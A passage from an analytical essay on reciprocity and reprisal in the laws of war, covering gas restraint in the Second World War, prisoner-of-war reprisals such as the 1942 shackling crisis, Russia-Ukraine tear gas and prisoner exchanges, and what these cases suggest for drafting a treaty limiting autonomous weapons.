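The same standard failed to identify a real breach in China. Shunroku Hata, who had commanded Japanese armies there, admitted in 1946 that his troops could use tear gas and sneezing gas at any time without asking. Deadlier gases required approval from imperial headquarters in Tokyo, and the record shows that Japanese forces used those too. Gas was therefore an approved tactic, which the Allies established only after the war.

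It is hard to know how much the lack of proof mattered. The United States was short of gas in the Pacific and did not want a gas war in Europe before the invasion of France, so a high standard of proof suited its preference not to act.

### Bari

On 2 December 1943 German bombers raided the Italian port of Bari, a supply base for the Allied armies. Burning debris set fire to the *John Harvey*, an American cargo ship, which exploded. The ship was carrying 2,000 mustard bombs, which the Allies kept within reach in case they had to retaliate. The mustard mixed with oil on the water and gave off a poisonous smoke. At least 617 servicemen and merchant sailors suffered mustard injuries and 83 of them died, along with an unknown number of civilians.

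Very few people in Bari knew about the mustard cargo. Medical staff gave warm tea to men soaked in mustard and oil and wrapped them in blankets, which left the poison on their skin for hours.

Both sides could have misread what had happened. Mustard burns after a German air raid looked like the result of a German gas attack, which Allied policy promised to answer. Germany could have taken the cargo as a sign that the Allies were about to use gas first. Overy describes this second risk as a general problem for the Allies, because the enemy might discover the stocks they needed for retaliation, assume the worst and strike first.

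General Eisenhower censored the news, with the approval of Roosevelt and the British War Cabinet. According to Iddon, the Allies feared that Germany would expect an imminent attack, while von Hippel puts more weight on Churchill's worry about German propaganda. The news leaked anyway, and the Combined Chiefs then admitted the accident. They said that the Allies would not use gas unless the enemy used it first, but were fully prepared to retaliate.

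Germany did not respond with gas. The statement was probably more useful than the secrecy, which delayed proper treatment and would have left German intelligence to draw its own conclusions about the cargo.

### Victims who could not answer

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and used mustard gas after an Ethiopian counterattack. Ethiopia, which had no gas of its own, began complaining to the League of Nations at the end of that year. *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale, 2023) recounts that the great powers opposed Ethiopia's request for an impartial inquiry.

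Japan used gas in China partly because Chinese troops were poorly defended against it. A 1939 Japanese army manual listed the failings of Chinese gas defences, including poor masks and too few of them. Hata said that Chinese troops would "break and run" as soon as sneezing gas appeared. According to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, nobody was ever held legally responsible for the use of gas there.

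Iddon finds the same pattern in later wars. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s against royalist fighters who had no chemical weapons. Iraq inflicted about 50,000 chemical casualties on Iran in the 1980s. In the 1991 Gulf War, facing an American coalition that had hinted at a devastating response, Iraq did not use gas on the battlefield.

These cases are consistent with deterrence, but other factors may also explain them. European and Japanese governments did not regard Ethiopians and Chinese as equals, and outside powers did little to defend either people. Churchill had written in 1919 that he strongly favoured using gas, mostly meaning tear gas, against "uncivilised tribes". The attackers may therefore have felt less reluctance as well as less fear of retaliation. Iran's case is puzzling because it began its own chemical weapons programme in 1983, yet there is no firm evidence that it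 ever retaliated in kind.

### Fear, habit or taboo

Historians still disagree about why the main powers did not use gas on each other in the Second World War. Moon is best known for his study of deterrence, *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (Moon, 1984), but he does not see deterrence as the only reason. Grunden summarises Moon as arguing that the United States did not use gas against Japan because of moral revulsion left over from the First World War, a policy of keeping gas for deterrence and retaliation, the small military advantage of gas, and a lack of preparation.

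The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues instead that militaries neglect weapons that do not suit their usual way of fighting, and that gas suited the German army badly. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, Legro (2000) argues that quick conventional victories and a shortage of raw materials led Germany to play gas down, though he accepts that fear of retaliation significantly influenced at least its armed forces. His is the more convincing account of the first years of the war, when Germany was winning without gas and many of its newest agents were not ready for use. It explains much less about 1943, when Germany was losing and had the nerve agents, and Hitler was discussing whether to use them.

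Richard Price, another political scientist, argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* that a stigma had set gas apart from other weapons. The best evidence for this view is that Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though both could expect retaliation. If fear of retaliation had been enough to protect cities from gas, it should have protected them from high explosives too.

The private record, however, contains little sign of a taboo. Churchill called it "absurd to consider morality on this topic" and compared changing attitudes toward gas to changes in the length of women's skirts. In 1940 he was ready to use gas first, on British beaches, if the Germans landed. In 1944 he wanted a plan to drench German cities with it, though the Chiefs of Staff opposed the idea. Dorsey, in *Holding Their Breath*, concludes that neither experts nor the public saw gas as taboo or obsolete.

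Fear of retaliation does least to explain why the United States did not use gas against Japan in the summer of 1945. Germany had surrendered, Japan could not hit American cities, and Japan had used gas first. General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, proposed using gas in the invasion of Japan, but his superiors refused on "moral and policy grounds". The atomic bomb soon made the question irrelevant, so we cannot know whether they would have kept refusing during an invasion with heavy casualties.

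Fear of retaliation was probably the main restraint on gas use by Germany from 1943 and by Japan from 1944. The stigma against gas helped less directly. It made "no gas" a rule that everyone recognised, so a threat to retaliate for any use was easy to understand. Bombing had no such rule, and each side could argue about what counted as a military target and whose bombs had strayed.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

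The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 removed the right to retaliate in kind that states had reserved in 1925. Its members promise not to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, or riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare. Russia and Ukraine are both members. Ukraine counts more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used such agents or other toxic chemicals, including about 3,000 in which soldiers needed medical care, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026). Russian drones drop grenades containing these chemicals to drive soldiers out of their shelters and into the line of fire.

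Ukraine (2025) told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, that its forces do not use tear-gas grenades. Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

In the best-documented case, a small commercial drone dropped a Russian-made grenade on a border-guard post near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. Laboratories approved by the OPCW found the tear gas CS in the samples. More than two years later, in November 2026, Ukraine published an investigation that attributed the attack to Russian forces, the first to do so, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

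The OPCW judged that the Ukrainian investigators' procedures met its standards, but it did not itself attribute the attack. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Russian envoy said the 79-page report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. On 19 November Ukrainian prosecutors also named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that he ordered attacks in the same area where his troops dropped at least seven grenades, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). He has not been tried, and Ukraine may never get him into court.

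Other governments have used sanctions and public pressure. In 2024 the United States sanctioned several Russian state bodies and companies over the use of tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. On 25 November 2026 officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop.

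Against weaker states, governments have gone further. Mattox notes that recent responses to chemical attacks have included cruise missile strikes. In 1997 the Clinton administration told the US Senate that it could respond to a chemical attack with any weapon it had, according to the Carnegie Council's *Rejecting the Threat of a Nuclear Response to Chemical Weapons Attack* (2001). Nobody has seriously threatened a nuclear power with such a response over tear gas. Sanctions have not stopped Russia from using tear gas grenades, though it is impossible to know how many it would have used without them.

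### When the threat holds

The first condition for fear of retaliation to hold is that someone can retaliate. This need not be the victim; Churchill's threat, for example, covered the Soviet Union. He had the bombers and gas to back it up, whereas Roosevelt had little to back up his promise to China in 1942.

Restraint is also easier to maintain when only the top of the government can order a breach. Japan could comply in 1944 by moving its chemical shells to depots, and the Allies could treat two incidents on Guadalcanal as the work of a few soldiers. Tear-gas grenades are harder to control because they are small and cheap, and any unit with a commercial drone can drop one.

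The last condition is that both sides can recognise a breach. Disputes in this history were far more often about borderline cases than about mustard or nerve gas. In 1915, Germany argued over the distinction between gas cylinders and projectiles. Japanese generals insisted that their sneezing gas was only "special smoke", and Tojo pointed out that police worldwide used tear gas.

Limits on autonomous weapons would probably meet the first condition in a war like the one in Ukraine, where both armies build drones in huge numbers. They are much less likely to meet the other two. If a platoon can reset a drone's targets, it can breach the limits without orders from above, and a new target list, unlike tear gas, leaves no residue in the soil for a laboratory to test.

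## Prisoners of war: hostages to each other's conduct

Two armies that hold each other's soldiers can answer a breach the same day, whereas France needed ten months after Ypres to release its first cloud of chlorine. Neither army has to win a battle or build a weapon first, because the people it could hurt are already in its camps. Each prisoner is in effect a hostage for how his own government treats the prisoners it holds.

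Prisoners of war came seventh in Morrow's ranking of compliance across eight subjects, ahead only of civilians, even though they ought to be the easiest case for reciprocity because each side holds the other's prisoners.

### Four problems and the treaties' answers

*The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties* (Morrow, 2001) gives some of the reasons, describing four problems states face when they try to agree on how to treat prisoners.

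A government cannot see for itself how the enemy treats prisoners. In the first months of the Pacific war, Japan refused to let the Red Cross visit American and Commonwealth prisoners, and it took their governments months, in some cases years, to learn how Japan was treating them. Deaths alone are weak evidence of mistreatment, since some American prisoners died when American submarines sank the Japanese ships carrying them. The treaties therefore have each side name a protecting power, a neutral state that looks after its interests in the enemy's country. That state's representatives list the prisoners, carry their mail and inspect the camps. The Red Cross does much of the same work. Morrow adds that a government with imperfect information should ignore small breaches and answer only large ones, because copying every reported breach can start a needless feud. Rare punishments then have to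 be harsher than the breach to deter as well as prompt ones would.

Neutral visitors are little help on the battlefield, where a prisoner is in most danger between raising his hands and reaching a holding area. Soldiers in even the most disciplined armies kill men who are trying to surrender, out of revenge or stress or because they do not want to guard them. German soldiers often killed American prisoners who had German items on them, assuming the items came from a dead comrade. The treaties mostly leave each army to punish its own offenders. An army knows more than its enemy about who did what, and punishment by the enemy tends to provoke retaliation. Many of these killings still go unpunished.

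Governments also disagree about what decent treatment is. The Soviet Union did not sign the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners because the convention allowed captors to treat officers and soldiers differently. The rules in force during the First World War entitled prisoners to the same food as the captor's own troops but were vague on much else. Germany failed to meet even the food standard when the British blockade cut its supplies, and the prisoners' ration fell to as little as half a pound of bread a day. Each later convention went into more detail on food, discipline, work and escape.

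The fourth problem is between a government and its own citizens. Conscripts serve more willingly if they think the state treats them fairly, and a treaty makes the state's promise to protect them after capture easier to believe. This gives a government a reason to care about soldiers who can no longer fight for it. Without such a reason, its captured soldiers are no use to the enemy as hostages.

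### Reprisals that worked

In March 1915 the British Admiralty decided to treat captured U-boat crews as war criminals in response to German attacks on shipping. It held them in separate detention centres, though Malpass (2016) notes that their treatment was not especially severe. Germany retaliated by moving British prisoners from prominent families into military and ordinary prisons. The prisoners' family connections helped build pressure in Parliament, and the Admiralty gave way.

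Germany used prisoners in reprisal again, far more brutally, in the spring of 1917. The British and French armies were using German prisoners as labourers near the front, and the French treatment of those on the Verdun battlefield was appalling, according to *The German spring reprisals of 1917*. The German army put British and French prisoners to work in its own trenches, under shellfire and on starvation rations, and encouraged them to write home about it (Jones 2010, *A Very Modern Action*). The letters were meant to stir up public opinion, and they did. The French and British governments overruled their generals and moved the German prisoners to safety, and Germany stopped the reprisals in May.

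The reprisals succeeded, but they also worsened the treatment of prisoners. By 1918 beatings and malnutrition were commonplace, and treatment harsh enough to count as a reprisal a year earlier had become normal.

Neutral governments had better results with less damage. Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and others mediated on and off throughout the war, and 1914-1918-Online's *Negotiating and Mediating Conduct of War* (2019) credits them with some improvement in the conditions of captivity. British and German delegates met at The Hague in 1917 and 1918 and agreed, among other terms, to limit the punishment for a simple attempt to escape to fourteen days, according to GG Archives' *King George V Letter to British POW's On Their Release in 1918*.

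According to Wylie and Cameron, the wartime experience of reprisals, repatriation and camp inspection largely inspired the new law on prisoners. The 1929 convention included the rule that "measures of reprisal against [prisoners] are forbidden". Britain, Canada and Germany all joined it.

### The shackling crisis

On 19 August 1942 a British and Canadian force raided the French port of Dieppe, and the Germans took about 2,000 prisoners. The Germans found an order to tie German prisoners' hands so that they could not destroy documents. On 2 September Germany threatened to shackle the Dieppe prisoners, but dropped the threat when Britain replied that no such order existed and that it would cancel one if it did.

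British commandos then raided Sark, in the Channel Islands, on the night of 3 October. They bound the hands of four German engineers and shot them when they tried to escape, according to Malpass. Germany renewed its threat. On 8 October the British cabinet noted that the convention forbade reprisals against prisoners, but decided to shackle an equal number of Germans if Germany shackled British prisoners. Germany shackled 107 officers and 1,269 other men, and threatened to shackle three more British prisoners for every German that Britain shackled. Britain shackled German prisoners anyway.

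The two sides also disputed the facts. The War Office denied that anyone had tied up prisoners at Dieppe or Sark and called the allegations lies, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age article *Laid in Fetters* (1942). But Roland Gravel, a Canadian gunner who was at Dieppe, recalled in Legion Magazine's *The ties that bind* that "we had orders to bind our prisoners" by the thumbs, with the cord looped around the neck. A historian's account in the ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners* also cites witness statements that the raiders tied up many Germans. Germany's complaint was therefore at least partly true, although its response was itself a breach.

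Britain had made a threat that it could not carry out alone. In October 1942 it held about 500 German prisoners, while Canada held nearly 17,000, according to *Les soldats d'Hitler détenus en terre canadienne* (Turcotte, 2014). London announced the shackling before it knew Canada's view. Canada reluctantly agreed, because an open split would have helped German propaganda. Most of the men shackled in Germany were Canadian, so Canada was endangering its own soldiers for a British policy. At Bowmanville, in Ontario, the attempt to shackle prisoners set off a three-day brawl.

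Churchill had earlier read a report on the reprisals of the First World War and concluded that Britain should avoid them, since Germany would probably retaliate beyond anything the British public would tolerate. He was right about the public, as Malpass found that most recorded attitudes to reprisals were negative. The *Spectator* wrote that "we cannot compete successfully with them in brutality". When one government has fewer scruples than the other, it can keep escalating until the other gives up.

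On 7 December Switzerland proposed that both sides unshackle their prisoners at an agreed hour on the 15th. Britain and Canada did so early, on the 12th. Vance (1995), in *Men in Manacles*, credits Canada with persuading Britain to stop, while Turcotte describes Canada as acting independently, partly to show that it was no longer taking orders from London. Germany kept its prisoners shackled. Hitler's government wanted a concession first, whereas tit-for-tat would have meant unshackling prisoners once the Allies had.

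By the following spring the dispute had narrowed to one exception, which Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, explained to the House of Commons on 21 April (Hansard, 1943). Britain had forbidden any general order to bind prisoners but allowed soldiers to bind them during an operation if they had no other way to prevent an escape. Germany wanted a ban in all circumstances and said that the exception made the British promise illusory. Both governments had signed a convention that required humane treatment but did not mention binding.

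Meanwhile the shackling became a formality. Some German guards left the chains in a box for prisoners to put on themselves, and Canadians learned to make keys from sardine tins. German officials had to hide this from their political leaders, and the Allied governments helped by keeping it out of the newspapers. By August 1943 Hitler seemed to be the only one who still needed persuading. In early November Carl Burckhardt of the ICRC obtained an assurance that shackling would cease on the 22nd, even if the order stayed in force. Nobody announced the change, so no government had to back down in public. New Zealand's official history, *Prisoners of War*, dates the end of shackling to 22 November, though Legion Magazine gives 2 December.

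Some historians see the crisis as the end of the gentlemanly war between Britain and Germany. Yet in October 1943, Germany and the Allies exchanged over 5,000 German prisoners for a similar number of British and Americans. Time's *The Prisoners Speak* reported that 900 Canadians were still in chains at one camp at the time. An earlier exchange had collapsed in October 1941, while the hospital ships waited in port, because Germany insisted on equal numbers and the Allies did not hold enough Germans until their victories in North Africa.

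### The executions near Annecy

French Resistance fighters had even less protection, because Germany did not recognise them as soldiers and executed many of those it caught. In the late summer of 1944, after the Germans had killed 80 captured fighters, the Resistance around Annecy, in the French Alps, announced that it would shoot 80 German prisoners. The ICRC asked for time to seek a German promise to treat captured fighters as prisoners of war. No promise came, and the French shot the 80 men.

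In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer notes that the Germans do not seem to have executed any more Resistance prisoners afterwards. The reprisal may have worked, but the German army was also retreating from France and had fewer chances to capture anyone. Even if it did work, the French had killed 80 men who had no say in German policy.

### Governments that did not want their soldiers back

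Death rates in captivity during the Second World War, as Morrow compiled them, differed enormously:

| Prisoners | Captor | Share who died in custody |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | about 60% |
| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% |
| American and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% |
| American and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% |
| German | United States and Commonwealth | under 1% |

Nazi racism explains much of why Germany treated Soviet prisoners worse than Western ones, but it cannot explain why Germany treated two groups of Polish prisoners differently. Germany mistreated the Polish soldiers it captured in 1939. Other Poles escaped to the West and fought in Polish units alongside the British, who warned Germany to treat them as Commonwealth soldiers. When Germany captured men from these units, it put them in the same camps as British prisoners and gave them the same Red Cross parcels. It also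 kept them apart from the Poles captured in 1939, although the Red Cross pressed it to put the two groups together. Both groups were Poles held by the same regime, but only the second had the backing of a country that held German prisoners. This is probably the best evidence that fear of retaliation protected prisoners.

The Soviet Union also held German prisoners, but the threat of retaliation did little to restrain either side. Germany ordered its troops to execute captured political officers. Stalin's Order 270 of August 1941 declared Soviet soldiers who surrendered to be traitors, liable to execution when they came home, so mistreating them put little pressure on Moscow. Soldiers at the front understood the danger better than their leaders did. One German who saw the SS massacre nearly 300 Soviet prisoners said, "It was already clear to us that it would have repercussions."

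Japan taught its soldiers that a man who surrendered no longer existed for his family or the nation. The United States generally treated the few Japanese it captured according to the convention, but Japan did not reciprocate. Morrow notes that Japan had treated Russian and German prisoners scrupulously in earlier wars, when it wanted the sympathy of Western governments, so national culture does not fully explain its conduct.

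Japan also tried to use prisoners to stop the bombing of its cities. After the first American air raid on Tokyo, its Enemy Airmen Act of 1942 classified raids on Japan as violations of international law, punishable by death or at least ten years in prison. According to the IILJ draft, Colonel Yoshinao Sato, an air defence officer, later testified that the law was meant to "give fears to the American mothers" and start an anti-war movement. The raids grew heavier. The United States expected bombing to help win the war, and the threat to a small number of airmen was far too small to stop it. Japan could offer no restraint in exchange because it could not bomb American cities on that scale.

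On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender on the radio, Sato and other officers at Fukuoka took 17 captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. The raids had ended, so the killings could not deter any. A military commission found Sato and 24 others guilty in 1948.

American policy since then also seems to depend on whether the enemy holds American prisoners. Peeler points out in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* that the United States gave captured Viet Cong fighters prisoner-of-war status, although the Viet Cong did not follow the rules, because it worried about Americans in enemy hands. It denied that status to the Taliban and al-Qaeda, who held few if any Americans. Two cases cannot settle the matter, and the officials who denied the status had long opposed granting it to fighters who broke the rules.

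### Prisoners in the Russia-Ukraine war

Russia and Ukraine have each held thousands of the other's soldiers and have exchanged them many times. They swapped 1,000 prisoners each over three days in May 2025, after talks in Istanbul, and 157 each on 5 February 2026. Ukrainian soldiers call captured Russians an "exchange fund", and the prospect of an exchange gives them a practical reason to take prisoners alive.

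The treatment of prisoners has been far less equal. In February 2025 the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine said it had recorded the execution of 79 Ukrainian soldiers in 24 incidents since the end of August 2024. Russian forces had shot many of them after they surrendered. The mission also recorded one killing of a wounded Russian soldier by Ukrainian forces in 2024, and said Russian public figures had openly called for the execution of captured Ukrainians. Almost all the released Ukrainians the UN interviewed described torture. Russian prisoners reported abuse too, mostly soon after capture, and it usually stopped once they reached an official camp. UN monitors can visit Russian prisoners in Ukraine, but Russia has not let them into its own camps.

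Exchanges probably survive because they are easy to enforce. Both sides hand over prisoners at about the same time and can count them. When prisoners are beaten in a closed prison, the other government's only evidence is the testimony of men who come home months later, and the only evidence of an execution in a trench may be drone footage. Ukraine could retaliate by mistreating Russian prisoners, but that would be unlawful, threaten the exchanges and discourage Russians from surrendering.

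### Limits without hostages

Using autonomous weapons gives neither side captives to retaliate against. If North's drones start hunting infantry, South has to threaten soldiers who are still armed and in the field. That threat works only if South has enough drones to do real harm and North's government minds losing infantry. The second condition is uncertain in the current war, since Russia has continued its attacks despite enormous casualties.

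Restraint would also be harder to restore with autonomous weapons. Guards in Germany could quietly unlock the shackles, and Swiss and Red Cross delegates could visit the camps to check. A drone attack on infantry cannot be undone, and no neutral inspectors work at the front to check whether such attacks have stopped.

The dispute over tying prisoners' hands, however, could easily recur. Britain and Germany argued for months about a single exception to a rule that both accepted. Two governments that agreed never to let drones select people as targets could have a similar argument over whether the rule protects a crew climbing out of a burning tank.

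## What the law allows in answer to a breach

If North's drones start to hunt infantry, most of South's possible responses need no special legal basis. South can shoot the drones down, bomb the factory that makes them, protest, or ask other countries to impose sanctions. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful response retorsion. If South's own limit on such drones was only a policy, dropping it to match North is also retorsion. South has to meet the strict conditions for a reprisal only if its response would otherwise be illegal.

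### The conditions for a reprisal

In 2005 the ICRC published a study of customary law, the rules that bind states through their shared practice even without a treaty. Rule 145 of the study, which the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reproduces, allows reprisals between states only under "stringent conditions", and only where no other rule forbids them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY (2000), described similar conditions in its Kupreškić judgment, which concerned a massacre of Muslim villagers by Bosnian Croat forces in 1993. Taken together, the conditions are roughly these:

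1. The enemy has already committed a serious breach.
2. The only aim is to make the enemy obey the law again.
3. Other means have failed, including a warning.
4. The reprisal is not excessive compared with the breach.
5. The decision comes from the highest political or military level, never from a local commander.
6. The reprisal ends as soon as the enemy complies.

Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, adds that a state must announce a reprisal as such and that the government must make the decision, which would rule out even a commander-in-chief acting alone. Requiring a decision by either the government or a commander-in-chief is an obstacle to automatic retaliation.

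Courts have applied the conditions for lawful reprisals. Milan Martić, the leader of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on the centre of Zagreb in May 1995 that killed seven people and wounded more than 200. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that the attacks could not count as a reprisal, partly because Martić had given no formal warning and had not tried all other means first.

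American doctrine also requires a state to investigate the facts carefully. A bombardment that kills civilians may have been an honest mistake, or lawful because the target was important enough. If South retaliates for a breach that never happened, South has broken the law. A reprisal does not have to copy the breach, but an exact copy is the easiest to defend, because nobody has to weigh one sort of harm against another.

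These conditions rule out one of the threats that worked in the repeated game. South cannot lawfully threaten to hunt North's infantry for the rest of the war, because a reprisal has to end when North complies. The lawful threat is closer to tit-for-tat, with a delay for the inquiry, the protest, the warning and the cabinet meeting. With the payoffs used earlier for North and South, tit-for-tat needed the next round to count for at least two-thirds as much as the present one. If the war has a one in ten chance of ending each month, South can take three months to respond and still deter the breach. With a four-month delay, the next round counts for only about 0.66 as much as the present one, which is just below the two-thirds needed.

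Under tit-for-tat, one breach can leave the two sides taking turns to punish each other. On paper, the law also prevents this, because a lawful reprisal is not a breach and North has no right to answer it with another. In practice, North will probably deny that it did anything wrong and call South's reprisal the original breach. The United States has historically been reluctant to use reprisals because the enemy might retaliate.

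### Who and what is out of bounds

States have gradually reduced the lawful targets of reprisal. In 1929 they excluded prisoners of war. The 1949 Geneva Conventions added the wounded, the sick, the shipwrecked, medical staff and their equipment, and civilians in occupied territory, and a 1954 treaty added cultural property.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, went much further. It forbids reprisals against any civilian or civilian property, and specifically against crops and water supplies, places of worship, the natural environment, and dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. It has 174 parties, not including the United States. The head of the American delegation that negotiated it wrote in 1978 that no nation could be expected to absorb massive attacks on its civilians without responding in kind. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly worried more narrowly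 that, without neutral monitors, the threat of retaliation was still needed to secure a minimum of humane behaviour. That concern is reasonable and would also apply to limits on autonomous weapons.

Britain joined the protocol in 1998 with a reservation. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain claims the right to take measures that the protocol otherwise forbids, but only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government, and only until the attacks stop. In effect, Britain accepted the customary conditions for reprisals but kept the option of targeting civilians. Germany, Italy and Egypt said that they would respond to violations with all means "admissible under international law". This wording doesn't settle whether they could attack civilians in reprisal, because the protocol is itself part of international law.

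The disagreement would matter less if the ban on reprisals against civilians were customary law, since it would then generally bind states that had not joined the protocol or had made reservations to it. In the Kupreškić judgment, the tribunal held that the ban was customary. The defendants had argued that Muslim forces had carried out similar attacks on Croats, and the tribunal replied that most of the laws of war are "not based on reciprocity", according to the ICTY's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000). It also thought that war crimes trials were becoming a better way to secure compliance, which looks optimistic a quarter of a century later.

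Britain's military manual calls the tribunal's reasoning unconvincing. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood pointed out that the tribunal did not need to settle the question, because both Croatia and Bosnia had joined the protocol and the villagers were already in the hands of Croat forces. Moir defends the tribunal's conclusion more than its reasoning. He thinks it more likely than not that the ban is now customary law, but doubts that it binds Britain and the United States, which have consistently objected to it.

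Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the protocol, so neither may attack the other's civilians in reprisal. Both have spoken of "symmetrical responses" to each other's attacks, but neither had clearly claimed a right of reprisal when Moir wrote.

### Forbidden weapons against soldiers

For parties to the protocol, the remaining targets are soldiers and military objectives, which an army may attack anyway. A reprisal against them therefore differs from an ordinary attack only if it uses a forbidden weapon, or a lawful weapon in a forbidden way. The United States already took this view in 1956, when it stated in an army manual that troops could lawfully use a forbidden weapon in answer to the mistreatment of prisoners. A treaty limit on autonomous weapons would therefore fall within the part of the law where reprisals are still allowed.

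The wording of the treaty would determine whether South could use a forbidden autonomous weapon in reprisal. In the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals with Weapons* (2025), the weapons lawyer Stuart Casey-Maslen argues that a state whose prisoners are being tortured could potentially use expanding bullets or blinding lasers against enemy combatants, but not a weapon banned by a treaty whose members promise "never under any circumstances" to use it. On his reading, Ukraine could not lawfully answer Russia's use of chloropicrin with a chemical weapon of its own.

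| Treaty | Wording | Use in reprisal against enemy soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | does not mention reprisals | possible, if all the conditions are met |
| Amended protocol on mines (1996) | bans reprisals against civilians and civilian objects "in all circumstances" | probably possible, since the clause protects only civilians |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) and mine-ban treaty (1997) | "never under any circumstances" | unlawful |

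Both protocols belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so the Geneva forum has no standard formula for reprisals.

Even if the treaty leaves room for reprisals, drones that hunt people raise a further difficulty, because every state has accepted the ban on reprisals against the wounded. If North's drones cannot tell a wounded soldier from a fit one, South probably could not lawfully release drones with the same defect, however many of its own soldiers had died. The ICRC doubts that such drones could spare the wounded, and if it is right, the most obvious response in kind would usually be illegal even as a reprisal. The response could be lawful if software can recognise the wounded, as the ICRC's critics argue, but the case for the limit would then be weaker.

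A soldier trying to surrender to a drone is a harder case. The American manual of 1956 allowed reprisals against enemy troops who had "not yet fallen into the hands" of the other side, and a drone cannot take a soldier into custody. An army could try to use this gap to justify a reprisal against him, although killing someone who has clearly surrendered is a serious breach in its own right.

### Ukraine and the mine ban

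An absolute promise can come under strain when the enemy has never made it, as happened with the mine-ban treaty. Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005 and cut its stockpile of anti-personnel mines from about 5.6 million in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, while it was fighting Russian-backed forces in the east. Russia never joined, and after its 2022 invasion it laid mines on a huge scale.

In June 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Roman Kostenko, a member of parliament, justified the decision by reciprocity: "We cannot remain constrained by agreements that our adversary ignores" (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Moves to Exit Anti-Personnel Landmine Ban Treaty*). Parliament approved the withdrawal in July, by the votes of 299 of the 334 members present.

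Ukraine could not leave the treaty during the war, however. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but if the state is then at war, it takes effect only when the war ends. Ukraine instead told the UN on 18 July that it was suspending the treaty. The official notice, the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), contains no argument beyond a reference to the Vienna Convention, the treaty that governs other treaties.

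*Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025), written by two lawyers from Ukraine's defence ministry in a personal capacity, sets out the argument for suspension. The Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties had not foreseen. The lawyers accept that the outbreak of a war would not be enough, since the mine ban was written to apply in war. They point to larger changes that Ukraine cites, including the collapse of the security assurances it received in 1994 and what it describes as Russia's intention to destroy it as a nation. They do not say whether these changes are enough, and they add that no court or other body is in a position to decide.

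Casey-Maslen calls the suspension unlawful. The treaty has no provision for suspending it, and its negotiators foresaw war, because they wrote a clause about withdrawing during one. In December 2025 the treaty's members affirmed at their annual meeting that it does not allow suspension, according to Mine Action Review's *Ukraine*. Norway, Austria, Switzerland and others lodged formal objections, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Casey-Maslen's legal argument is the stronger one, but it has had little effect on the battlefield. Mine Action Review also reports that Ukraine has continued to use and produce mines, although Russia uses far more.

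Ukraine has not claimed that its mines are a reprisal. It would have had trouble doing so even under a treaty with looser wording, because Russia did not break the mine ban by laying mines. Ukraine would have needed to point to another breach, such as the use of mines against civilians, which the amended mines protocol prohibits Russia from doing.

The suspension is in some ways worse than a reprisal would have been, because a reprisal has to stop when the enemy stops its violations. According to the explanatory note to Ukraine's bill, the suspension is to last until the threat to the country's independence is gone, whatever Russia does about its own mines. Russia therefore gains nothing under this policy by laying fewer mines.

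Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the Ottawa Treaty, Poland last in February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). They withdrew in peacetime, when the treaty allowed it. Governments watching Ukraine's difficulties had a reason to leave early, and members of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same if they came to expect a war with a country outside it.

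### What a treaty on autonomous weapons could say

If a new treaty did not mention reprisals, South could answer North's breach in kind, against North's soldiers, once it had met the legal conditions for a reprisal. North would have reason to fear retaliation, though it would be delayed by weeks or months. South would also have a reason to keep the forbidden software ready, much as the Allies kept mustard bombs in Italy.

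A treaty on autonomous weapons that copied the amended mines protocol and banned only reprisals against civilians would leave this threat in place. The ban would add little for members of Additional Protocol I, which already prohibits such reprisals. It would matter more for the United States, which rejects that general ban but accepted the narrower one for mines.

The wording "never under any circumstances" would take away South's lawful option of responding in kind. South could still return fire, impose sanctions and prosecute, and it might be able to use some other forbidden weapon in reprisal, such as expanding bullets, if no absolute promise covered it. But answering a breach of one rule by breaking another could spread the damage. Still, the absolute wording is simple, leaves no room for a government to pass off a planned breach as a reprisal, and gives members no legal reason to keep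 the weapon in reserve.

That last advantage is smaller for autonomous weapons than for gas. A country can destroy its mustard shells, but a drone that is allowed to hunt tanks may need only new software to hunt people. North would know that South could change the software quickly, and might not trust South to obey the law after heavy losses. So an absolute ban would probably weaken deterrence less than it appears to on paper, but only because North would expect South to break it.

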